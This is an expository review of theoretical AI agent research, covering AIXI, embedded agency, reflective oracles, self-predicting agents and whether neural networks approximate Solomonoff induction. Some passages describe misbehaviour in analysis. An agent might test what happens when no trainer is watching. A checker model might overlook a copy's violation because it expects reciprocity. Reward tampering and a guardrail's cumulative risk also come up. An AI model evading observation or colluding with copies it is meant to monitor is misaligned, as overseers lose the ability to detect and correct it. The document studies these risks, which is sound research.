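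Bengio and colleagues see Scientist AI as a tool for scientists, an aid in research on more advanced AI, and a guardrail for agents that other people build. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Uncertainty is useful here because the guardrail is more likely to block an action when the predictor can't rule out harm. It was harmful in the KL theorem because an agent with a KL limit has more freedom to act strangely when the predictor can't rule out that a person would do the same.

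To keep the system from acquiring goals, Bengio and colleagues would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects in the world. The objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so they expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate. In current systems, by contrast, they see signs that more training makes deception more likely.

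This guarantee applies to the best solution, which a real network only approximates. Even the best solution may not be safe if the arguments about malign hypotheses are right, because they apply to a perfect Bayesian predictor with no goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior will favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas. This is the same unresolved dispute about program lengths as in Christiano's argument.

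People could also turn the predictor into an agent. Anyone who asks it which step is most likely to achieve a goal, takes the step and asks again has built a planner that uses the predictor as its model of the world. The guardrail leaves some risk even if its estimates are accurate. If it blocks every action with a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes a million actions just below the limit will cause harm about 100 times. A stricter limit would block more of the new and useful actions, whose effects are the least certain.

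Predictions can also change what they predict. A published election forecast may affect how people vote, so a system could make its forecasts more accurate by choosing self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but the answer then applies to a different world from the one where people read the forecast and act on it.

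## An agent that is part of its environment

A forecaster, like any real agent, is part of the world, so publishing a forecast can change what it describes. Hutter's definition of AIXI places the agent outside its environment. AIXI sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it, but its working memory is on a tape that the environment can't reach, and its computation has no physical location. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, whose thoughts are unaffected when the character on the screen gets hurt.

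Researchers call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of thing. An agent without this boundary is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment it reasons about. Any machine that approximated AIXI would be embedded, because it would run on a computer that somebody could unplug or crush.

### The anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that such a machine might drop an anvil on its own head. The essay is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

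Suppose the computer is inside a robot's head and an anvil is within the robot's reach. AIXI can learn in detail what anvils do to computers. Xia proposes adding a scanner that reads the robot's transistors, and AIXI would learn to predict those readings too. But AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later cycle, given everything it has observed. No observation can change this assumption, because it is part of the formula rather than one of the hypotheses. AIXI would therefore think of the crushed computer as a broken tool. If it had learned that grit on the camera lens blurs its view, it might even expect to see better once the camera was smashed.

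AIXI has no hypothesis in which something alters its computation, as the anvil example illustrates. The Cartesian boundary causes this defect and two others.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent as powerful as itself. The resource-limited AIXItl has the same problem because it runs for far longer than any program it considers. Those programs have up to l bits and run for up to t steps, while AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps, or about 10³⁰ times t when l = 100. Bensinger concludes that two identical machines of this kind could never fully understand each other, and that neither could apply what it learned about the other's computations to its own.

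AIXI also has no account of how to reason about improving itself. *failures of an embodied aixi* points out that if AIXItl's output is connected to its own source code, the result is no longer AIXItl. A commenter there expects that it would act as AIXItl for one step and then probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification. Improvements are also harder to test in advance than damage, because an agent can run a slower copy of itself but not a version that needs more computing power than it has.

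### Could AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

Xia suggests that the operators could train AIXI by lowering the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. AIXI is so good at finding patterns that it would generalise from eight dangerous objects to a ninth.

Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI to predict its trainers. If they don't recognise a danger, AIXI expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid the danger. AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when somebody is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is. Small punishments also won't deter AIXI from pursuing a large enough reward, even an unlikely one. If AIXI gives a 1% probability to a reward of 1,000 at the bottom of a cliff, the expected reward for jumping is 10, and an expected punishment of 5 won't prevent it.

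But AIXI might not need trainers to learn that some actions end its percepts. Cole Wyeth points out in a comment on Bensinger's essay that AIXI's hypotheses include the silent programs that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, and that one of these can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger therefore goes too far when he argues that AIXI would never strongly expect its percepts to end, because a program that stops is always more complex than some program that carries on. However, each step AIXI survives is evidence against these silent programs.

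AIXI can still gather evidence that some events cut its commands off from the world. Another commenter describes hypotheses in which, after a certain action, AIXI's output no longer affects the world and a subroutine inside the program controls the robot instead. If an anvil damages that subroutine, the reward falls. Engineers could make such hypotheses more plausible by unplugging an arm, or by switching off one of several robots that share a single AIXI. According to Wyeth, Hutter also expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. An agent that uses its camera to watch its own hand write will form a model of nearly all its hardware.

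Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn that the arm depends on its motor without learning that its own choices depend on the computer. It might expect to keep affecting the world in some other way after the anvil falls, perhaps more easily without a clumsy body. He compares it to people who believe that brain damage impairs the mind but that death frees it.

Whether AIXI can learn about its computer depends partly on how it treats its past actions. Suppose engineers use an electrode to make the robot turn left when the formula selects "right", and the history records "left". If AIXI accepts this record, it treats "left" as its own action and learns nothing about the electrode. A modified AIXI could recalculate what it would have chosen at each step and compare this with what the camera shows. It would then treat the electrode as a part of the environment that turns its "right" into "left".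 The physics that explains the electrode also predicts what an anvil would do, so this agent could avoid the anvil without ever representing that its choices depend on a computer.

One commenter objects that children make the same kind of mistake, and that his own would have been maimed or killed without parental supervision. Bensinger accepts that every learner makes mistakes for lack of data, but he argues that AIXI also has the wrong prior, which more data may not fix. He concedes, however, that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrives at a conception of death. The anvil objection therefore seems weaker against an AIXI that engineers first expose to harmless interference than against one they simply switch on.

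### Predicting one's own actions

Designers could also try to remove the boundary by having the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses predicts the whole history, including the agent's actions. When the agent takes action a after history h, the weight of each hypothesis ν changes:

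$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}$$

Here ξ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI updates its weights only when a percept arrives. Joint AIXI also treats its own action as evidence, so hypotheses that gave the action a high probability gain weight before the next percept arrives.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. The worry is that joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its behaviour correctly and realizability fails.

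Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice. For some infinite sequence of choices, the probability the predictor gives to the correct reward infinitely often drops below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such drops reduce the probability of the whole sequence of rewards to less than 0.003%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI never gives the same rewards a probability below the prior weight of the short program "reward equals action".

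The failure depends on the missing probability in the universal prior. One can remove the gap at each step by dividing by the total:

$$\hat\xi(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid h)}$$

For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

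The negative result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. No program could generate the sequence the adversary needs. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in a reasonable environment. The theorems cover only prediction, and the objections about anvils and self-improvement remain informal.

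### Agents that reason about their equals

Two AIXIs that meet have a similar problem. Neither has a hypothesis that contains the other, so realizability fails for both. Game theorists call their version the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Suppose a player gives some weight to every strategy in a class and plays the best response to those beliefs. The class contains a grain of truth if that best response is also in the class. Players who reason this way can then give some weight to the strategies the others actually use.

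A small example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. One class of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some fixed step, or until either player defects, and defect from then on. If a player is nearly sure that the opponent will start defecting at step 10, the best response may be to start at step 9, which is also in the class. This class contains a grain of truth, but only for one game that both players know. Larger classes are difficult because the best responses depend on each other. Player 1 has to simulate player 2, who is simulating player 1, and so on without end.

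Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. One can ask whether the probability q that program T produces a certain output on input x is greater than p, and the answer is

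$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{yes}) & \text{if } p<q\\ 0\ (\text{no}) & \text{if } p>q\end{cases}$$

If p equals q exactly, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers avoid a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output A with a probability above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs A with a probability of exactly one half, which is when the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

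When a program might never produce an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs. An agent that predicts this way has no missing probability left to interpret as death, so its hypotheses would have to represent death as an event in the world.

Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. If the players know the game and repeat it indefinitely, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by changing only its own strategy. If they don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting for a while as though it were true. The probability that each player is within ε of its best response then goes to 1, for any positive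 ε. A single set of strategies achieves this in every computable game.

These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely, although nobody can tell from the approximations how close they are. AIXI isn't limit-computable unless it is allowed to take slightly suboptimal actions. Surprisingly, then, widening the hypotheses to include equally powerful agents makes the agent easier to compute.

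Reflective oracles let AIXI reason about its equals, but only under strong assumptions. All the players have to consult the same oracle, and many different oracles satisfy the definition. Convergence could take arbitrarily long. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles, but they consider it a serious limitation that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

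### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines a solution to the grain of truth problem with an agent that predicts itself. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that generates both its actions and its percepts, including the behaviour of any other agents. As with joint AIXI, the agent's own actions change its beliefs about the universe it is in. The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, because Bayes' rule can't determine what would follow from an action the agent is certain not to take.

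The agent's true universe contains the agent itself, so its hypotheses must include universes with agents like it. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such hypotheses. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. This is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. If the agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions about itself and others converge to the truth.

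Such agents can cooperate where AIXI would not. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, let each player get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The weights in this example are invented:

| The agent | The other player | Weight of the universe | The agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 | 0 |
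| Defects | Cooperates | 0.1 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent cooperates, it rules out the last two universes. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 1.6. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. AIXI doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the other player. It would assign a probability of 0.5 to the other player cooperating in either case, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2.

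Philosophers call the first method evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. With these payoffs, the evidential agent cooperates if it is more than 75% sure that the other player will make the same choice. Against an exact copy of itself, it is certain of this, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

The agent needs a reason to expect this similarity. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI systems may come from the same base model, or may arrive separately at similar solutions to similar problems. The universal prior also favours similarity. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size in a universe takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe.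 That may be very little information, however, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent would reach a threshold like 75%.

In repeated games, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays nearly the best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates because it expects defection to be mirrored may never find out whether it would be, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests the threat that keeps it obedient.

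Meulemans and colleagues present cooperation as an advantage, as it would be in a negotiation between AI systems that represent different people. But it could be harmful if a company uses one copy of a model to check another. A checker that reasons this way might overlook a violation because it expects its copy to do the same when their roles are reversed. Whether it did so would depend on each copy's goals.

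Self-prediction may also help with the anvil. One of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues define looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then act as its model of itself predicts. Suppose a blow to the head would leave the robot pressing buttons at random, earning 0.2 per step where good choices would earn 0.9. AIXI's formula values each step after the blow at 0.9 because it assumes that the choices will still be good. The self-predicting agent values each one at 0.2 if it gives enough weight to universes in which blows have this effect. It still has to learn that blows do this, but unlike AIXI, it has hypotheses in which its own later choices get worse.

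### Does self-improvement need a theory of embedded agents?

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 survey *Embedded Agency* treats the boundary between agent and environment as the main error in existing theories of rational agents. A real agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. On this view, a proof about AIXI may assume away the hardest part of the problem.

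In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that the objections are strong in principle but thinks they may matter less if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace. Self-improvement so far looks more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting itself. He gives the Löbian obstacle as an example of a problem that has lost relevance. An agent that trusts only proofs can't prove that a successor using the same rules of proof is trustworthy, because a consistent system of proof can't establish its own reliability. Engineers release new versions of a program without such a proof.

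Wyeth's argument about self-improvement is a good one. If one system writes another and tests it, the successor is an ordinary object in the first system's environment and the test results are ordinary evidence, so the boundary between agent and environment can remain. But tests may not reveal how a much more capable successor would behave outside them, and the argument would be weaker if improvement became too fast for people to check each version.

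The argument applies less well to copies. A developer who runs many copies of the same model already has agents in the twin's position, however slowly the model improves. AIXI is a poor guide to how these copies would treat each other, because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose.

In the comments on his essay, Wyeth imagines a trained system that reflects on itself, realises that it is embedded, and stops caring about reward because reward is just another part of physics. He isn't sure that embeddedness is the right way to understand this danger, or that the danger is real. AIXI can't illustrate the danger because its goal is on the agent's side of the boundary, where nothing AIXI learns can change the goal.

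## Computable approximations and neural networks

Most of the proofs so far concern agents that no computer can run. How well they apply to real systems depends partly on how closely a computer can approximate those agents. Some researchers have simplified AIXI enough to run it on a computer. Others ask whether neural networks already predict roughly as Solomonoff induction does.

### How far AIXI is from computable

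A program can approach the universal prior's probability for a string from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print the string. A prediction is harder to compute because it is the ratio of two such probabilities. Suppose after an hour the program has found a total weight of 0.05 for the string so far and 0.04 for the string followed by a 1, so its estimated probability of a 1 is 0.8. After two hours the weights are 0.08 and 0.04, which gives 0.5. After three hours they are 0.09 and 0.07, which gives 0.78. The weights never fall, but the prediction goes up and down before it settles, so it is only limit-computable.

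Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approach Solomonoff induction's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If a program could, a second program could use it to write ones until the rising estimate for another 1 passed one half, then write a 0 and start again. It would always get to the 0, because Solomonoff induction eventually learns any unbroken run of ones. Solomonoff induction would then give more than half its probability to the wrong bit infinitely often on a sequence that a program can generate, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

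AIXI's actions are harder to compute than its predictions. If two actions are equally good, the ranking of their estimated values may keep switching forever, so a program that reports the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. For this reason, as Leike and Hutter showed, AIXI is limit-computable only if it is allowed to take slightly suboptimal actions. The program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is clearly higher. Because the estimates converge, it changes its choice only finitely many times.

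Any working predictor has to stop calculating and commit to a number. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument supplies a computable sequence that it never learns. Theorists measure the error with log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. On Putnam's sequence the predictor loses at least one bit per step, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the gap between them grows without limit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that this program takes about as long to run as the predictor itself. Adding the program to the predictor's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also computable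 and there is another sequence that it never learns.

### Cutting AIXI down to size

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its plan will bring. AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. This requires about t × 2^l steps per decision. If t is a billion and l is 100, which allows programs of about a dozen characters, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years for each decision.

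In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces AIXI's set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. One tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last bit was a 1, and also use the bit before it if the last bit was a 0. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, in time proportional to that depth. The agent also replaces AIXI's exhaustive search through possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far.

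Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran the Monte Carlo agent on three of its original tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a three-card poker game, and a search for a goal on a four-by-four grid. With enough computing time, the agent can play all three optimally. But its trees looked back at most 96 bits, so it can't represent an environment in which something from a thousand steps ago matters, and realizability holds for it only in very small worlds.

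Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the search. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. For each action, it predicts what would follow if it then carried on as it usually does, and it picks the action with the highest predicted value. The first proof that this leads to good behaviour relied on assumptions that critics considered unjustified. Kim and Lee show that those assumptions are unnecessary if the agent sometimes acts at random and its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

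### An agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee also remove the model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense: Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of actions directly and never predicts observations. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only its own return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. Its estimate of an action's value is

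$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

where ψ(z | h, a) is the probability it gives to return z after history h and action a. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it chooses at random.

The return for a step is known only H steps later, so AIQI uses several predictors in turn. With a horizon of 12 and 12 predictors, the predictor used at step 41 has learned from the returns of steps 5, 17 and 29. The return for step 29 includes rewards up to step 40, so it is complete by step 41.

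Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance ε, AIQI can be configured so that its shortfall from the best policy eventually stays within ε with probability 1. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this when ε is below 1/4. The theorem requires demanding settings. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, they include a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 levels of return and more than 1,300 predictors. The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own returns, which depend on how AIQI behaves. Reflective oracles can provide such hypotheses, but no computer can run a reflective oracle.

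Kim and Lee therefore used context trees in their experiments instead. Over eight runs of each game, this version did better than the Monte Carlo agent for the same computing time, because it doesn't have to simulate any futures. To keep the running time manageable, they had cut the Monte Carlo agent's runs short and, in the grid, also reduced its number of simulations, so the comparison is weak evidence about which agent would be better with plenty of time.

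AIXI keeps one clear advantage over AIQI because it can use a model of its environment to plan. Suppose a game lasts several moves. Playing 1 on every move earns a reward of 1, starting with 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other move earns 0.2. AIQI watches an earlier player who, after starting with 1, completes the sequence only 10% of the time. It correctly learns that starting with 1 has earned 0.1 on average, so it chooses another start and gets 0.2. An agent with a model of the rules would see that it could complete the sequence itself and get 1.

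| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts after any sequence of actions | Searches all plans over its lifetime | No |
| AIXItl | Nothing directly; it runs programs that state the value of their own plans | Takes the highest claim from a program with a proof | Only in principle |
| Monte Carlo agent | Percepts, from recent bits | Samples plans over a short horizon | Yes |
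| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own later actions | Compares next actions only | Only with simpler hypotheses |
| AIQI | Its own return | Compares next actions only | Only with simpler hypotheses |

These differences matter for safety. Operators could query the Monte Carlo agent's model for what it predicts they would observe after an action, and inspect the plan behind that action. Self-AIXI also has a model they could query, but it has no plan to inspect. If an AIQI predicts a return of 0.9 from opening a door, that number doesn't show what the agent expects to find there. The program that makes the prediction may well contain a model of the world, since in some settings a capable agent must have learned one, but nobody would know where in the program to look.

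AIQI also weakens one step in Cohen's argument about reward tampering. His agent calculates that testing the camera is worthwhile. AIQI doesn't calculate this, so it would run the test only by chance or if similar tests seemed to have increased its reward in the past. But AIQI never stops taking random actions. If it acts at random once in 10,000 steps and has ten actions, it tries each of them about once in 100,000 steps by chance alone. If one of those actions destroys it, it won't survive much longer than that.

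### Why no learner can start without a bias

Very few people build agents from context trees today, so it matters more whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that something like this approximation is needed to explain why networks work at all.

Suppose an unknown function maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range. We observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to know where it sends 0. Most people would guess 0. The sixteen unobserved inputs could each have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Exactly one in 19 of these functions sends 0 to 0, and the same is true for every other possible output. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every function therefore learns nothing about where the function sends 0 from the three observations.

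One of the rival functions is

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The product is zero at all three observed points, and f(0) is 9. Statisticians usually recommend choosing from a small set of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The straight lines form a set of 361 functions and include the obvious answer. But the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also form a set of 361, and that set contains the rival. The size of a set doesn't tell us which small set to use. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, because a learner that does better than chance on some functions must do worse on others.

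Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we can't have learned to expect simple functions from experience alone, because that is just another learning problem. If every sequence of puzzles is equally likely, the puzzles solved so far give no information about the next one. They make the same point about evolution with a huge imaginary population of creatures, each born with a random function from the puzzle. A creature survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days all the survivors have answered correctly three times, but only one in nineteen survives the fourth day. Evolution can produce good learners only because simple molecular machines arise more often than complicated ones, so the functions it starts with aren't uniformly random.

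### Starting from what is already known

Solomonoff induction gets around the theorem by giving more weight to short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already look up. Their example is an AI program that uses a command line with internet access. Typing out *Hamlet* takes many characters, but a command that downloads it takes very few, so *Hamlet* counts as short from that vantage point. No short command can download next year's share prices. The learner can also download programming languages with short commands, so the choice of starting language makes little difference.

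Let q be the information available at the vantage point and M^q the Solomonoff predictor whose programs can read q. Let p be the complete code of a rival predictor μ_p, including any data stored in it. Theorem 3 in their paper is that for every sequence x,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; MI^q(p:x)+c$$

L is the total log loss, so the left-hand side is how much higher the Solomonoff predictor's loss is than the competing predictor's. MI is the algorithmic mutual information, which is roughly how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when p is available as well as q. The constant c depends only on the basic universal machine.

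Suppose x takes 10,000 bits to describe from the vantage point and 9,700 bits given the rival's code as well. The rival can then beat the Solomonoff predictor by a total of at most 300 bits plus c, however long x is. A predictor that does much better on next year's share prices must contain information about those prices that isn't available at the vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. An older bound used the full length of the rival's code, which could be enormous for a network that starts from random weights. Those weights contain no information about x, so they don't count toward the new bound.

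The theorem shows that no other predictor can do much better than the Solomonoff predictor without extra information. It doesn't guarantee that the Solomonoff predictor will be accurate, and Ebtekar and colleagues are clear about this difference. The vantage point makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it gives no reason to expect that hypotheses easy to reach from our position are more likely to be true. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which have limited computing time, so we need experiments to assess them.

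### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach Solomonoff induction to networks directly. They gave random programs to a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Since some programs never stop, they limited the programs to L bits, s steps of computation and n symbols of output. The corresponding prior is

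$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

for strings of up to n symbols. It approaches the universal prior as the three limits grow.

The network learns from how often each continuation appears in its training data, so it doesn't have to search through programs itself. If nine in ten training sequences that begin with 0110 continue with a 1, the network minimises its average loss by giving 1 a probability of 0.9 after 0110. Random programs produce sequences with the frequencies that the prior assigns to them, so a network that minimises its loss makes the same predictions as the prior. This requires unlimited data, a large enough network and a training method that finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic, so they ran experiments.

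The researchers compared several types and sizes of network, including transformers, which underlie current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The clearest result comes from simpler data, generated by random context trees up to 24 symbols deep. Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for this data, so the researchers could measure exactly how close the networks came to it. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. The LSTMs also did well on sequences four times as long. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that transformers did worse on lengths they hadn't been trained on and attributes this to how they encode positions.

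Larger models again did better at predicting the output of random programs, and large transformers could apply what they had learned to other tasks. Young reports that transformers outperformed the other networks on this data. But nobody can compute the full Solomonoff predictions for comparison, so the experiment shows that networks improve with size but not how close they come to those predictions.

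Ebtekar and colleagues use the no-free-lunch argument to caution that training on random programs determines the network's behavior only on sequences like those it has seen. Many different networks would fit the same training data but make different predictions on everything else. If the trained network does well on new sequences, its success must be partly due to a bias it had before training.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

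Several researchers have looked for such a bias in untrained networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a few yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. They set the weights at random and recorded how often each function came up. The frequency was close to 2^−K̃, where K̃ measures the size in bits of a table of the function's outputs after a standard algorithm compresses it. By that rule, a function whose compressed table is ten bits longer comes up about a thousand times less often. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

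Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings in a wide network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking settings at random until one fits the data would therefore tend to produce a function that a small network can represent. Ebtekar and colleagues find this promising because small networks can encode small logic circuits. They also say that nobody yet knows whether this bias extends to all short programs, or what it means for the training methods people actually use.

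The compression algorithm in Mingard's experiment is a poor substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. It works by finding repeated patterns, so it can compress a million ones but hardly the binary digits of π, even though a short program prints them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this a general objection. A language model can achieve a low prediction loss by learning the statistics of text, without weighting programs by 2^−ℓ(p). Its bias may correspond to a restricted machine instead of a universal one. The objection seems right about what the evidence establishes, but it doesn't show that networks lack a wider bias.

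Other evidence is weaker still. Young reports that Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei found in 2025 that language models improve more when trained further on examples they had predicted badly than on those they had predicted well. A Bayesian predictor would also change more after a surprise, but so would almost any learner that adjusts in response to errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about Solomonoff induction in particular.

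### What training adds

Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas developers train a language model on a collection of documents and then use it to continue a new one. Young points out that joining the documents into one long string isn't equivalent to training on them separately. If the documents were sorted by date, for example, the predictor could learn that order as well.

His alternative assigns weights to universal machines as well as to programs. Suppose two machines start with equal weight, and each of 20 documents is twice as probable under the first as under the second. After those documents, the first machine has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the second and dominates the prediction of the next document. Young proves that the resulting predictor is always equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. On this account, training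 selects the language in which the predictor measures simplicity.

Not knowing the source of the documents adds a limited amount to the predictor's loss. If the machine that generates them starts with a weight of 2^−1000, the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than that machine over the whole collection. Spread over a million documents, that is a thousandth of a bit per document. But the predictor can't use the documents to distinguish between machines that give them the same probabilities. A machine with a dogmatic prior about a situation that never comes up in the documents would therefore keep its weight relative to an ordinary machine.

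### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg doubts that it means anything to say that networks approximate Solomonoff induction, because any computable predictor can count as an approximation, even one that always gives both bits a probability of one half. We can design a universal machine that runs only this predictor within the limits on time and program length, and runs other programs once the limits are raised. The predictor then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on that machine. The same doubt applies to the claim that networks prefer simplicity. Any predictor can be translated into a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers likely, so every predictor prefers what is "simple" in some code.

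This is a strong objection to loose claims about language models, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues. They chose their machine and limits in advance and then tested how well networks predicted the machine's output, so the results could have shown their claim to be false.

Sterkenburg has a further reason to doubt that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor. If the coin flips that produce the programs land on 1 nine times out of ten, a program's weight no longer depends only on its length, but the result is still one of Solomonoff's universal priors, on a different machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove almost the same theorem because they wanted to draw programs from a skewed distribution without losing universality. The skewed distribution gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

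The choice of machine matters more in practice than the phrase "up to a constant" suggests. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, their probabilities for the same string can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Defenders of the theory often reply that the difference fades as data accumulate, and that computable approximations solve the problem of incomputability. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that they can't give both replies. Two universal priors converge on the same predictions if a computable process generates the data, but two computable approximations of them need not, so the choice of machine may still affect an approximation's predictions however much data it has.

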